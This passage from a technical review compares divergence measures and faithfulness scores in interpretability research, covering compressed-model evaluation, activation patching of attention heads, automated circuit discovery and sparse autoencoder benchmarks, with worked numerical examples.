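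They ran the comparison on three question-answering datasets and four models, and report that Jensen-Shannon gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation. They show these results in charts and give no numbers in the text. The test is better evidence than the three-token argument because human labels mark the correct sentence, so its standard doesn't depend on any divergence.

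Jensen-Shannon may do well here because, when summed over an answer, it gives more weight to one large shift than to many small ones. Suppose deleting one sentence moves a single token's probabilities from 50/50 to 100/0, while deleting another moves ten tokens from 50/50 to 55/45. Total variation adds up to 0.5 in both cases, but Jensen-Shannon adds up to about 0.22 in the first and 0.013 in the second. This helps if the right sentence mostly affects a few tokens. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", Li and colleagues found the largest divergence at "two". Total variation could work better for a task in which many small shifts matter.

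### Cutting off the tail

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given position. Researchers often simplify this tail of unlikely tokens, and how they do it can change the result.

One option is to merge the unlikely tokens into a single "other" category. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026) proves that merging tokens can never raise total variation or Jensen-Shannon, and a step in the proof shows the same for KL. Merging can, however, lower KL drastically. In the main example, merging the second and third tokens lowers KL(P‖Q2) from 0.059 to 0.0006, but KL(P‖Q1) only from 0.039 to 0.037. The merge alone therefore reverses the order of the two models under KL.

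Merging or leaving out unlikely tokens can have little effect on the measured divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, kept the original model's 64 most likely tokens and merged the rest. Using the full vocabulary instead raised KL by a median of 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predictions for prompts that do and don't reveal the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

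The other option is to discard the tail and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Unlike merging, this can raise a divergence. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained five models on English text and ten on plant DNA, five with each of two tokenizers. All had the same architecture, and models in each group of five differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers hid some tokens and compared the models' predictions for them by Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence.

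At first, the DNA models seemed to agree with one another about as much as the text models did. Rochkoulets and colleagues then kept only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. As they lowered that share, the distance between DNA models grew, while the distance between text models barely changed.

The DNA models had looked similar because they spread their predictions over many tokens. The vocabulary had 4,096 tokens, so a model certain of its answer would have a KL divergence of 12 bits from the uniform distribution. The text models averaged more than 10 bits, while the DNA models averaged about 3 bits with one way of splitting the sequences and less than 1 bit with the other.

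Discarding the tail can also exaggerate disagreement. Suppose two models give every token almost the same probability, with tiny, independent random differences. Their total variation is close to zero. If a researcher keeps only the more likely half of each model's tokens, the two sets will share about half their tokens, and total variation will rise to about 0.5. The DNA models can both spread probability almost evenly across tokens and still differ in which tokens they rank slightly higher. Reporting only one of the two results would mislead readers.

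### Compressed models

Developers compress language models to save memory, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or deleting some weights (pruning). They want the compressed model to behave like the original, so compression is a good test of whether a divergence predicts changes users would notice.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that benchmark accuracy, the usual check, missed many changes. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which the paper calls flips.

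Dutta and colleagues explained why the two kinds of flip nearly cancelled out. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so compression is more likely to change wrong answers. When they compressed a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers to MMLU exam questions changed, against 13.2% of its incorrect ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer also has a fair chance of landing on the right one. They recommended reporting both flips and KL, which had a rank correlation of 0.981 with each other on MMLU.

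Qamar and colleagues later measured total variation and Jensen-Shannon for five models at several levels of quantization. One 4-bit version of Teuken-7B lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, although the total variation between its next-token predictions and the original's was 0.56. To three decimal places, the two divergences never ranked two compressed versions of the same model in opposite orders on the same benchmark, but they sometimes did so for versions of different models. On all four benchmarks, 2-bit Gemma-2B had a higher Jensen-Shannon divergence from its original than 2-bit LLaMA-3.2-1B did, but a lower total variation.

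Neither divergence reliably predicted flips on a given benchmark. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, a 4-bit version of Gemma-2B changed 98.7% of its answers at a total variation of 0.166, while the 2-bit version changed 4.6% at 0.269. The 4-bit version had switched from always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other, and its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Total variation covers the whole vocabulary, while a flip depends only on which of a few options scores highest.

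Total variation and changes in the most likely next token are much more closely related over long stretches of text. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. At each position, she gave both versions the same preceding text and checked whether they had the same most likely next token. The share of positions where it differed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. No theorem guarantees this, and the ratio later fell to 0.91 for one new model on computer code.

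KL tracked the rate of changed tokens less consistently. Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the model with the higher rate had the lower divergence.

| Pairs compared | KL in the wrong order | Total variation in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
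| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

The small-change formula explains why. At each position, KL grows with the square of the change, so the number of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the square root of KL. But reported KL values are already averaged over positions. Suppose KL is 0.01 at every position in one text, while in another it is 0.1 at one position in ten and zero elsewhere. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first and about 0.03 for the second, so the first should have about three times as many changed tokens. Felicio found this kind of concentration in solutions to maths word problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

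KL and total variation are therefore almost interchangeable for comparing two compression methods on the same model and text. But a reader who compares KL values from two different papers has a roughly one in ten chance of picking the wrong model as the more faithful one, if the difference in changed tokens is large enough to count.

Developers also can't tell from a low divergence whether the compressed model is better or worse. In *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Over all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. They defined "closest" as the range where the correlation stopped being significant,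 so this result is partly built in. In that range, KL still correlated with the number of answers that changed between right and wrong (0.94 and 0.55), but it didn't show whether the changes were improvements.

In Felicio's example, two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL on maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. But one lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8.

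### Which question each divergence answers

KL(P‖Q) measures how badly Q predicts what the original model produces. It suits a researcher checking whether an intervention has nearly eliminated something the model used to do, even rarely. Researchers also use it to score circuits and sparse autoencoders, where it is just as sensitive to rare tokens. It is a poor choice when zero probabilities come from limited data, because they can make it infinite. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) estimates distributions by asking a model the same question many times, so an answer missing from one sample gets a probability of zero. The paper uses total variation and Jensen-Shannon, which stay finite.

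Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information a single token gives, on average, about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. In the main example, it is 0.015 bits for Q1 and 0.005 bits for Q2. It suits comparisons in which neither distribution is the reference, such as those between two models trained separately.

Total variation is the lowest rate at which two models can produce different tokens when they share their randomness so as to match as often as possible. That rate is 10% for Q1 and 1% for Q2. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Xian and colleagues note that total variation is exactly the rejection rate when the method preserves the large model's output distribution. Felicio also tested the version in which both models always choose their most likely token. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens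 with an average error of 1.1–2.4%, while predictions from KL were off by 2.5–5.1% on maths and about 18–22% on code.

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one output distribution into the other, given a chosen distance between each pair of outcomes. It is most useful when outcomes have a natural order, such as ratings from 1 to 5, where a move from 4 to 5 should count for less than a move from 1 to 5. For a whole vocabulary, a researcher would need to justify the distances between tokens first, then check whether another reasonable choice reverses the ranking.

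## Does the measure decide which parts of a network seem responsible for a behaviour?

Interpretability researchers often try to list the components that produce a behaviour, usually starting with single attention heads. These are the units inside an attention block that each carry some information from one position in the text to another. Researchers patch one head at a time and list the heads whose patches change the output most. The measure they use for that change can affect which heads they list.

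### Patching one head at a time

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much this matters. Their main example was the task that Mahale later used, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this task by hand, so Zhang and Nanda had a list of heads to compare their results with.

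Each patching experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a changed sentence. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with the saved output from the clean run.

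If the patch brings back the answer "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Zhang and Nanda measured the recovery in three ways:

- Probability effect = *P*(Mary) in the patched run − *P*(Mary) in the corrupted run.
- Logit difference effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted), where LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is usually between 0 (no recovery) and 1 (full recovery).
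- KL effect = KL(clean‖corrupted) − KL(clean‖patched). It is positive if the patch brings the whole output distribution closer to the clean one.

They patched every head in turn and averaged the effects over 500 sentences. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. In a second corruption, they replaced the first "John" and the first "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" unchanged. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

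| Corruption | Measure | Heads that raise the right answer | Heads that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| | KL | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" replaced | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| | Probability | 9.9 | none |
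| | KL | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

With the first corruption, every measure gave the same list of helpful heads. Changing the corruption replaced every head on the list except head 9.9, because the two corruptions remove different information and so patching traces different steps of the computation. The measure mattered most for the two heads that work against the right answer, which only logit difference found with both corruptions.

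Logit difference also produced the longest list of helpful heads on two other tasks. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Logit difference detected five helpful heads, KL four and probability three. In the other task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function, and the counts were seven, three and two (a head counts once for each position in the text at which it matters). On both tasks, the other two measures also detected every head that probability detected. The differences between measures were mostly in which of the weaker heads they detected.

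The measure can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and Nanda asked where in a sentence GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. An earlier hypothesis was that this happens at the last token of the subject. They patched groups of five neighbouring feedforward blocks at each token and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject, this ratio was 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference, so the last token seems more important than the middle ones under probability but less important under logit difference. When they swapped in another subject instead, the last token ranked higher under both measures, but the ratio was 4.33 under probability and only 1.22 under logit difference.

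### Heads that lower the right answer

Probability misses harmful heads because it can't fall below zero. After the first corruption, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could have an average effect below −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, so a harmful head had to push the probability almost to zero to be detected. Head 11.10, with an effect of −0.022, did not reach the threshold.

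Suppose "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.03. A head that adds 2 to its logit raises the probability by 0.156, while a head that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 0.026. Measured by logit difference, the two effects are the same size.

Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation by changing the starting probability. When they corrupted the second "John" with noise instead of another name, "Mary" kept a probability of 0.13, and using probability as the measure detected both harmful heads. When they replaced all three names with random ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and the same measure detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding probability as a measure.

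The noise caused a different problem, which changing the measure wouldn't fix. Under both probability and KL, head 0.10 seemed to work against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism they were trying to study because it produces activations unlike any in the model's training.

They prefer logit difference for another reason too. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. It makes the model more likely to output a name, but doesn't favour "Mary" over "John". Patching it can raise the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference. A researcher studying the choice between names would want to leave this head out, while one studying why the model outputs a name at all would want to include it.

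Heimersheim and Nanda add that the logits are roughly a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that always adds 1 to the logit difference gets about the same score whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability depends on what the probability was before. The log-probability avoids some of this dependence but saturates once the model is confident. With two possible answers, raising the probability of the right one from 95% to 99.9% increases the log-probability by only 0.05 but the logit difference by about 4. Accuracy can be even more misleading, because a component gets credit only if it happens to push the right answer into first place.

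Logit difference can give false positives, though. The corrupted model is usually confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery. Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" 90% and "Mary" 3%, a logit difference of −3.4, and the clean run gives the reverse. A patch that damages the model enough to make both names equally likely moves the logit difference to 0. The formula then gives an effect of 0.5, as if the head had restored half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately to catch this.

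They think the choice of measure matters more for exploring a model than for confirming a finished circuit, where they expect all reasonable measures to agree. The evidence on whole circuits gives less support for this expectation.

### Why a first-order estimate fails with KL

Patching every connection in a model separately takes a lot of computing power, since even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation as

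(corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the activations at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, applies this idea to the connections between components.

The estimate fails if the measure is KL from the unmodified model and the researcher takes the gradient at the unmodified model. KL is zero there and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. The derivative of KL(P‖Q) with respect to a token's logit is *q* − *p*, which is zero for every token when Q equals P. Every connection therefore gets a score of zero, however important it is.

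For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, and replacing an activation would make the two equally likely. The KL divergence is 0.37, but its first-order estimate is 0. The logit difference falls by 2.2, and a first-order estimate of this change is exact if the activation affects the logits linearly, because the slope of the logit difference with respect to the logits is the same everywhere.

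One solution is to use logit difference. Another is to average the gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted activations, as a later version called EAP-IG does (IG stands for integrated gradients). In the example, even a single gradient taken halfway gives an estimate of 0.33.

KL also shrinks small effects when researchers actually run the patch. Near the unmodified model, KL grows with the square of the change in the output. If one component shifts the logits a tenth as much as another in the same direction, it gets about a tenth of the score under logit difference but only about a hundredth under KL. A threshold that keeps both components under logit difference may therefore drop the weaker one under KL.

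### Why the first automatic method used KL

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless uses KL divergence in its algorithm, ACDC. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and computes the KL between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit. If KL rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

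ACDC actually replaces each signal, so the zero gradient isn't a problem. Conmy and colleagues' main objection to logit difference is that a circuit's value can be higher or lower than the full model's. An algorithm that maximizes logit difference discards harmful heads, since removing them raises the score. An algorithm that tries to match the full model's value keeps helpful components while the circuit's value is too low, but removes them when it is too high, because removing them brings the circuit closer to the target. The result then depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the connections. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the circuit shrank, compared with 3.55 for the known circuit.

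KL avoids this because any departure from the full model raises it. It also works for any prediction task, since the researcher doesn't have to choose a right and a wrong answer. Conmy and colleagues call it the "least flawed" of the measures they tried. On the indirect-object task, KL recovered the circuit found by hand better than logit difference did. But on the Python documentation task, ACDC worked well with the task's own measure, a variant of logit difference, and less well with KL.

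These comparisons assume that the circuits found by hand are correct, which Conmy and colleagues themselves doubt. KL only partly solved the problem of harmful heads, because ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds, where it also kept many other connections.

Zhang and Nanda's preference for logit difference is compatible with Conmy and colleagues' preference for KL. A researcher who examines one head at a time can use the sign of the logit difference to see whether the head helps or hurts. An algorithm that only raises or lowers a total can't use the sign this way, so a measure that has its best value at the full model is safer. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL also responds to changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

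### How a circuit can score above 100%

Researchers often report a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

100% × LD of the circuit / LD of the full model.

Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 6 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 3, so the full model has a logit difference of 3. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones scores 200% of the full model's logit difference. A circuit with only half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads scores 100%, the same as the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem.

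Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the formula but changed other parts of the test. The original test replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues also tried replacing only the signals on connections outside the circuit. This raised the scores substantially, and the median was well above 100% when they followed the circuit's specification of which connections matter at which positions. They consider this version the closest to Wang and colleagues' claim.

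Using signals from individual sentences gave lower scores than using averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues replaced whole heads. Ignoring the positions in the specification also lowered the score. The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the name that appears twice came first in the sentence.

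The 87% is also a ratio of means, and the mean of the ratios is substantially higher. Scores vary widely between sentences whichever average is used. Many were far above or below 100%, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, handles scores above 100% by reporting two numbers. Both combine a faithfulness ratio, which is 0 for the fully corrupted model and 1 for the full model, over circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve, so it rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalizes circuits that do either better or worse than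 the full model.

Suppose one method finds circuits with a ratio of 0.9 at every size and another finds circuits with a ratio of 1.3. The second method scores better on performance (1.3 against 0.9), but the first scores better on distance from 1 (0.1 against 0.3). A method that tends to leave out harmful components will usually look better on performance than on distance. A developer who wants a small network that does the task would care about performance, but a researcher trying to explain the model should care about distance, because the model's mistakes and uncertainty are part of what needs explaining.

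### Do better scores go to better circuits?

None of this shows whether the higher-scoring circuit is the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that a circuit can't score higher just by keeping more of the model. The researchers used four tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, in models trained on ordinary text, and ten tasks in InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known circuits.

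They scored each circuit twice. The first score, faithfulness, was the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 prompts, where lower is better. The second was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit's top choice matched the full model's, even when the model was wrong. On the greater-than task, they instead counted any later year as correct. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the circuit with the better KL score has the lower second score.

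First they made circuits by swapping connections in and out of the known circuits. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, KL misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs on the four tasks in ordinary models and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Then they ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, which produced 1,680 circuits. They compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task. In the ordinary models, KL misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep by gradient descent), 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

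Most of these mistakes were small, with a median loss of agreement of 0.67 percentage points. The researchers tested each prompt with three different replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this loss is two answers out of 300. They counted every reversal, however small, and many reversals of this size could be noise from the choice of prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more, and those 36 are less than 1% of all the pairs compared. Discovery methods tend to produce circuits of similar quality, so the circuits ranked by KL were often nearly tied.

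Larger mistakes were more common with other replacement signals. When the researchers used zeros instead of signals from other prompts, KL misranked 2,192 of the same pairs, and 506 of them lost at least 5 points.

### The measure or the replacement signal?

The researchers also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference, which is the probability of the right answers minus the probability of the wrong ones. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the discovered circuits in ordinary models. All three scores came from the same runs, so the table separates the effect of the measure from the effect of the replacement signal.

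| Replacement signal | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Average over prompts | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |

Changing the measure shifts the misranking rate by at most 3.4 points, while replacing signals with zeros instead of signals from other prompts raises it by more than 20. A coin flip would misrank about 42% of these pairs, since about 15% have equal agreement and can't be misranked. With zeros, all three measures do only slightly better than a coin flip.

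On InterpBench, by contrast, logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference. When the replacements were zeros, all three measures misranked between 26.9% and 28.9% of pairs.

The three measures misrank circuits about equally often, but largely on different pairs. Across all three replacement signals, the researchers made 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits in ordinary models. In 43% of them, at least one measure misranked the pair and at least one other didn't. A researcher who switches measures will therefore often pick a different circuit without being more likely to pick the better one.

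The choice of measure can matter a lot on a single task. Among the circuits made by swapping connections, with zeros as the replacement, KL misranked 20% of pairs on the indirect-object task, while logit difference misranked 79%. KL did worse on the greater-than task, misranking 53% of pairs compared with 25% for logit difference. So neither measure is safer in general, and how well each one works depends on the combination of task and replacement signal.

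On the Python documentation task, probability difference misranked 53% of pairs even with signals from other prompts, while the other two measures misranked about 6%. This may be because probability difference subtracts the total probability of the wrong options from that of the right answer. Suppose a fairly good circuit gives the right answer 30% and the wrong options 50% in total, for a score of −0.20. A badly damaged circuit that gives them 2% and 5% scores higher, at −0.03. When circuits often get the answer wrong, as they do on this task, damage that lowers the probability of every option can raise the score.

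Heimersheim and Nanda are right that agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any one of them. When all three measures preferred the same circuit, and the circuits differed in agreement with the model, the preferred circuit was the worse one in 21% of comparisons. For KL alone, the figure was about 34%. But 21% is still a high error rate for a result that three measures support.

The replacement signal matters so much partly because it helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with one from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while replacing it with zeros destroys the positions and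 makes the connection seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit but searched with signals from other inputs, which made their algorithms look worse than they were. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same kind of replacement signal as the search, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* offers a related explanation, which it calls context distortion. A circuit's components still receive inputs from outside the circuit. When researchers replace those inputs, the components operate under conditions that never occur in the full model. One circuit can then score better than another because the unusual inputs disrupt it less.

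To test this, the researchers picked 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment. In 53 of them, both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47, one was the known circuit. The loss of agreement had to be at least 0.5 points, and KL had to misrank the pair on both sets of prompts, which rules out many reversals due to noise. They then restored some of the full model's signals on connections outside the circuits and checked whether KL now ranked the better circuit higher. For each pair, they tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. They counted a pair as repaired only if a selection that worked on the first set of prompts also worked on the second.

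Restoring groups of connections repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections. Of the 50 pairs misranked with signals from other prompts, 49 could be repaired, so even realistic replacement signals can distort the comparison.

The test shows that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. Each pair had up to 50 chances to flip, and the researchers had no control group, such as pairs that KL ranked correctly. If random restorations flipped those pairs nearly as often, the repairs would mainly show that the rankings are fragile. Restored signals can also give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself, so the researchers present the test as a diagnosis and not as a new way to score circuits.

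### Answer agreement is also a measure

A defender of KL could object that agreement with the model's answers is only another measure, and a crude one. It depends only on the top answer, so a circuit that gives that answer 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Suppose the full model is 90% confident on 99 prompts and almost undecided on one. A circuit that matches every probability closely but picks a different answer on the undecided prompt has 99% agreement. Another circuit that is only 55% confident on every prompt, but always picks the model's answer, has 100%. The first has the lower KL divergence, and many researchers would also prefer it.

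The researchers accept that KL and agreement needn't give the same ranking, since a small change near a tie can flip an answer while a larger change elsewhere may not. They reply that the important question is whether following KL leads to substantially worse behaviour in practice. They also argue that agreement is a meaningful measure, because the known InterpBench circuits agree with their models on at least 97.3% of answers, the published indirect-object circuit agrees with its model on 99%, and agreement generally falls as the researchers swap out more of a known circuit.

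This reply works for the large losses. On the greater-than task, with zeros as the replacement, the circuits that KL wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 points less accurate on average, which is too large a loss for subtle differences in confidence to justify. The reply doesn't work as well for the typical misranked pair of discovered circuits, where the loss is a fraction of a point and KL may reflect a real difference in the probabilities.

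The researchers also always measured agreement using replacement signals from other prompts, even when they computed KL using averages or zeros. Some of the extra misranking with zeros may therefore come from comparing two different tests. If they had measured agreement using zeros too, KL with zeros might have predicted it better.

The researchers acknowledge that agreement with the model's answers can't show which circuit the model really uses, either. On the Python documentation task, the published circuit matches the model's answers only 34% of the time, and the circuits that Edge-SP found average 37%. The automatic circuits are slightly better by this standard, but a circuit can give the same answers as the model and compute them differently.

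## Which sparse autoencoder is best, and by which score?

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction from the dictionary and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Developers usually defend a new design by showing that it beats older ones on some score. But the scores measure different parts of the autoencoder, and some are much noisier than others, so which design ranks best often depends on the score.

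### From squared error to recovered loss

The most direct score is the mean squared error between activations and their reconstructions. Explained variance puts the same information on a more readable scale:

1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations).

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for perfect reconstructions and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always guessing the average activation. On the same activations, it always ranks autoencoders in the same order as mean squared error. Cosine similarity can rank them differently because it ignores the length of the activation vectors.

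An autoencoder that uses 200 latents per token will usually reconstruct activations better than one that uses 20. Researchers therefore compare designs at the same average number of active latents, or plot reconstruction error against that number.

For reconstructions put back into the model, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, use a score called loss recovered:

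(*H*₀ − *H*) / (*H*₀ − *H*orig).

Here *H*orig is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, *H* is its loss with the reconstructions inserted, and *H*₀ is its loss with the activations replaced by zeros. Suppose these are 2, 3 and 12. The score is 90%, even though the reconstructions typically cut the probability the model gives the correct next token to 37% of its original value. The score is high because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss far more.

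A similar score uses the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Unlike KL, loss depends only on the token that actually came next, so an improvement on one token can cancel out damage on another.

### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

Suppose an activation has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the later layers turn them into a logit difference of 2*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ between two tokens that are equally likely before any error. An error of 0.5 in *x*₁ shifts the logit difference by 1, while the same error in *x*₂ shifts it by 0.1. The squared error is 0.25 in both cases, but the KL is 0.120 for the error in *x*₁ and 0.00125 for the error in *x*₂, because the later layers use *x*₁ more.

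More generally, a small error *e* changes the logits by about *Je*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. KL is about half the variance of these changes, weighted by the original probabilities.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. At every layer, the reconstructions increased KL and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee also ruled out one simple explanation, that autoencoders tend to make their latents too small.

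A commenter on Gurnee's post objected that random points are too easy a comparison. If most directions don't affect the model's output, a random error will mostly do no harm, while an autoencoder's errors fall in directions that do affect it. The result would then be unsurprising, though squared error would still predict KL poorly. Another commenter partly repeated the experiment on the first two layers of two small models, matching cosine similarity instead of distance. In GPT-2 small's first attention layer, even random changes produced a very large KL.

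*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later reported that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

Another response was to change the training objective. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) lists Braun and colleagues' 2024 work among attempts to do this. Their end-to-end training penalizes changes in the model's output instead of relying only on squared error in the activations. This brings the objective closer to what KL measures, but it doesn't guarantee that each latent represents one concept.

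### The reversals in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and gave them eight scores.

| Score | What the researcher tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstructions inserted. |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which texts activate it. |
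| Sparse probing | How well a probe detects a concept from only the few latents most related to it. |
| Absorption | Whether a latent such as "starts with S" stays silent on some S-words because narrower latents have taken over. |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but little else. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the latents for gender stops a probe from using gender to guess a profession. |
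| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's probe more than the others. |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. |

SCR is the share of a biased probe's lost accuracy that is restored by removing the latents for the bias. If a biased probe has an accuracy of 60%, an unbiased one has 90%, and removing the gender latents raises the biased probe to 75%, the score is 0.5. TPP is the drop in the targeted probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other probes' accuracy. If removing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the score is 0.17.

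The main reversal concerns Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries. The first few thousand latents must rebuild the activation on their own, and so must each larger set that includes them. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they led on five of the eight scores (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at the usual 40 to 200 active latents. But with fewer than 100 active latents, they came fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders.

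Among the other designs, p-anneal consistently beat Gated on absorption but did worse than Gated on loss recovered. ReLU, the oldest design, came last on loss recovered but had the best result on sparse probing with a single latent, though only when it used more than 200 latents per token.

Any score that rewards good reconstruction from few latents also rewards absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" activates both on a text about pigs. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", it can reconstruct the same activation with one latent. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for every possible activation would reconstruct each activation perfectly from a single latent without explaining any of them.

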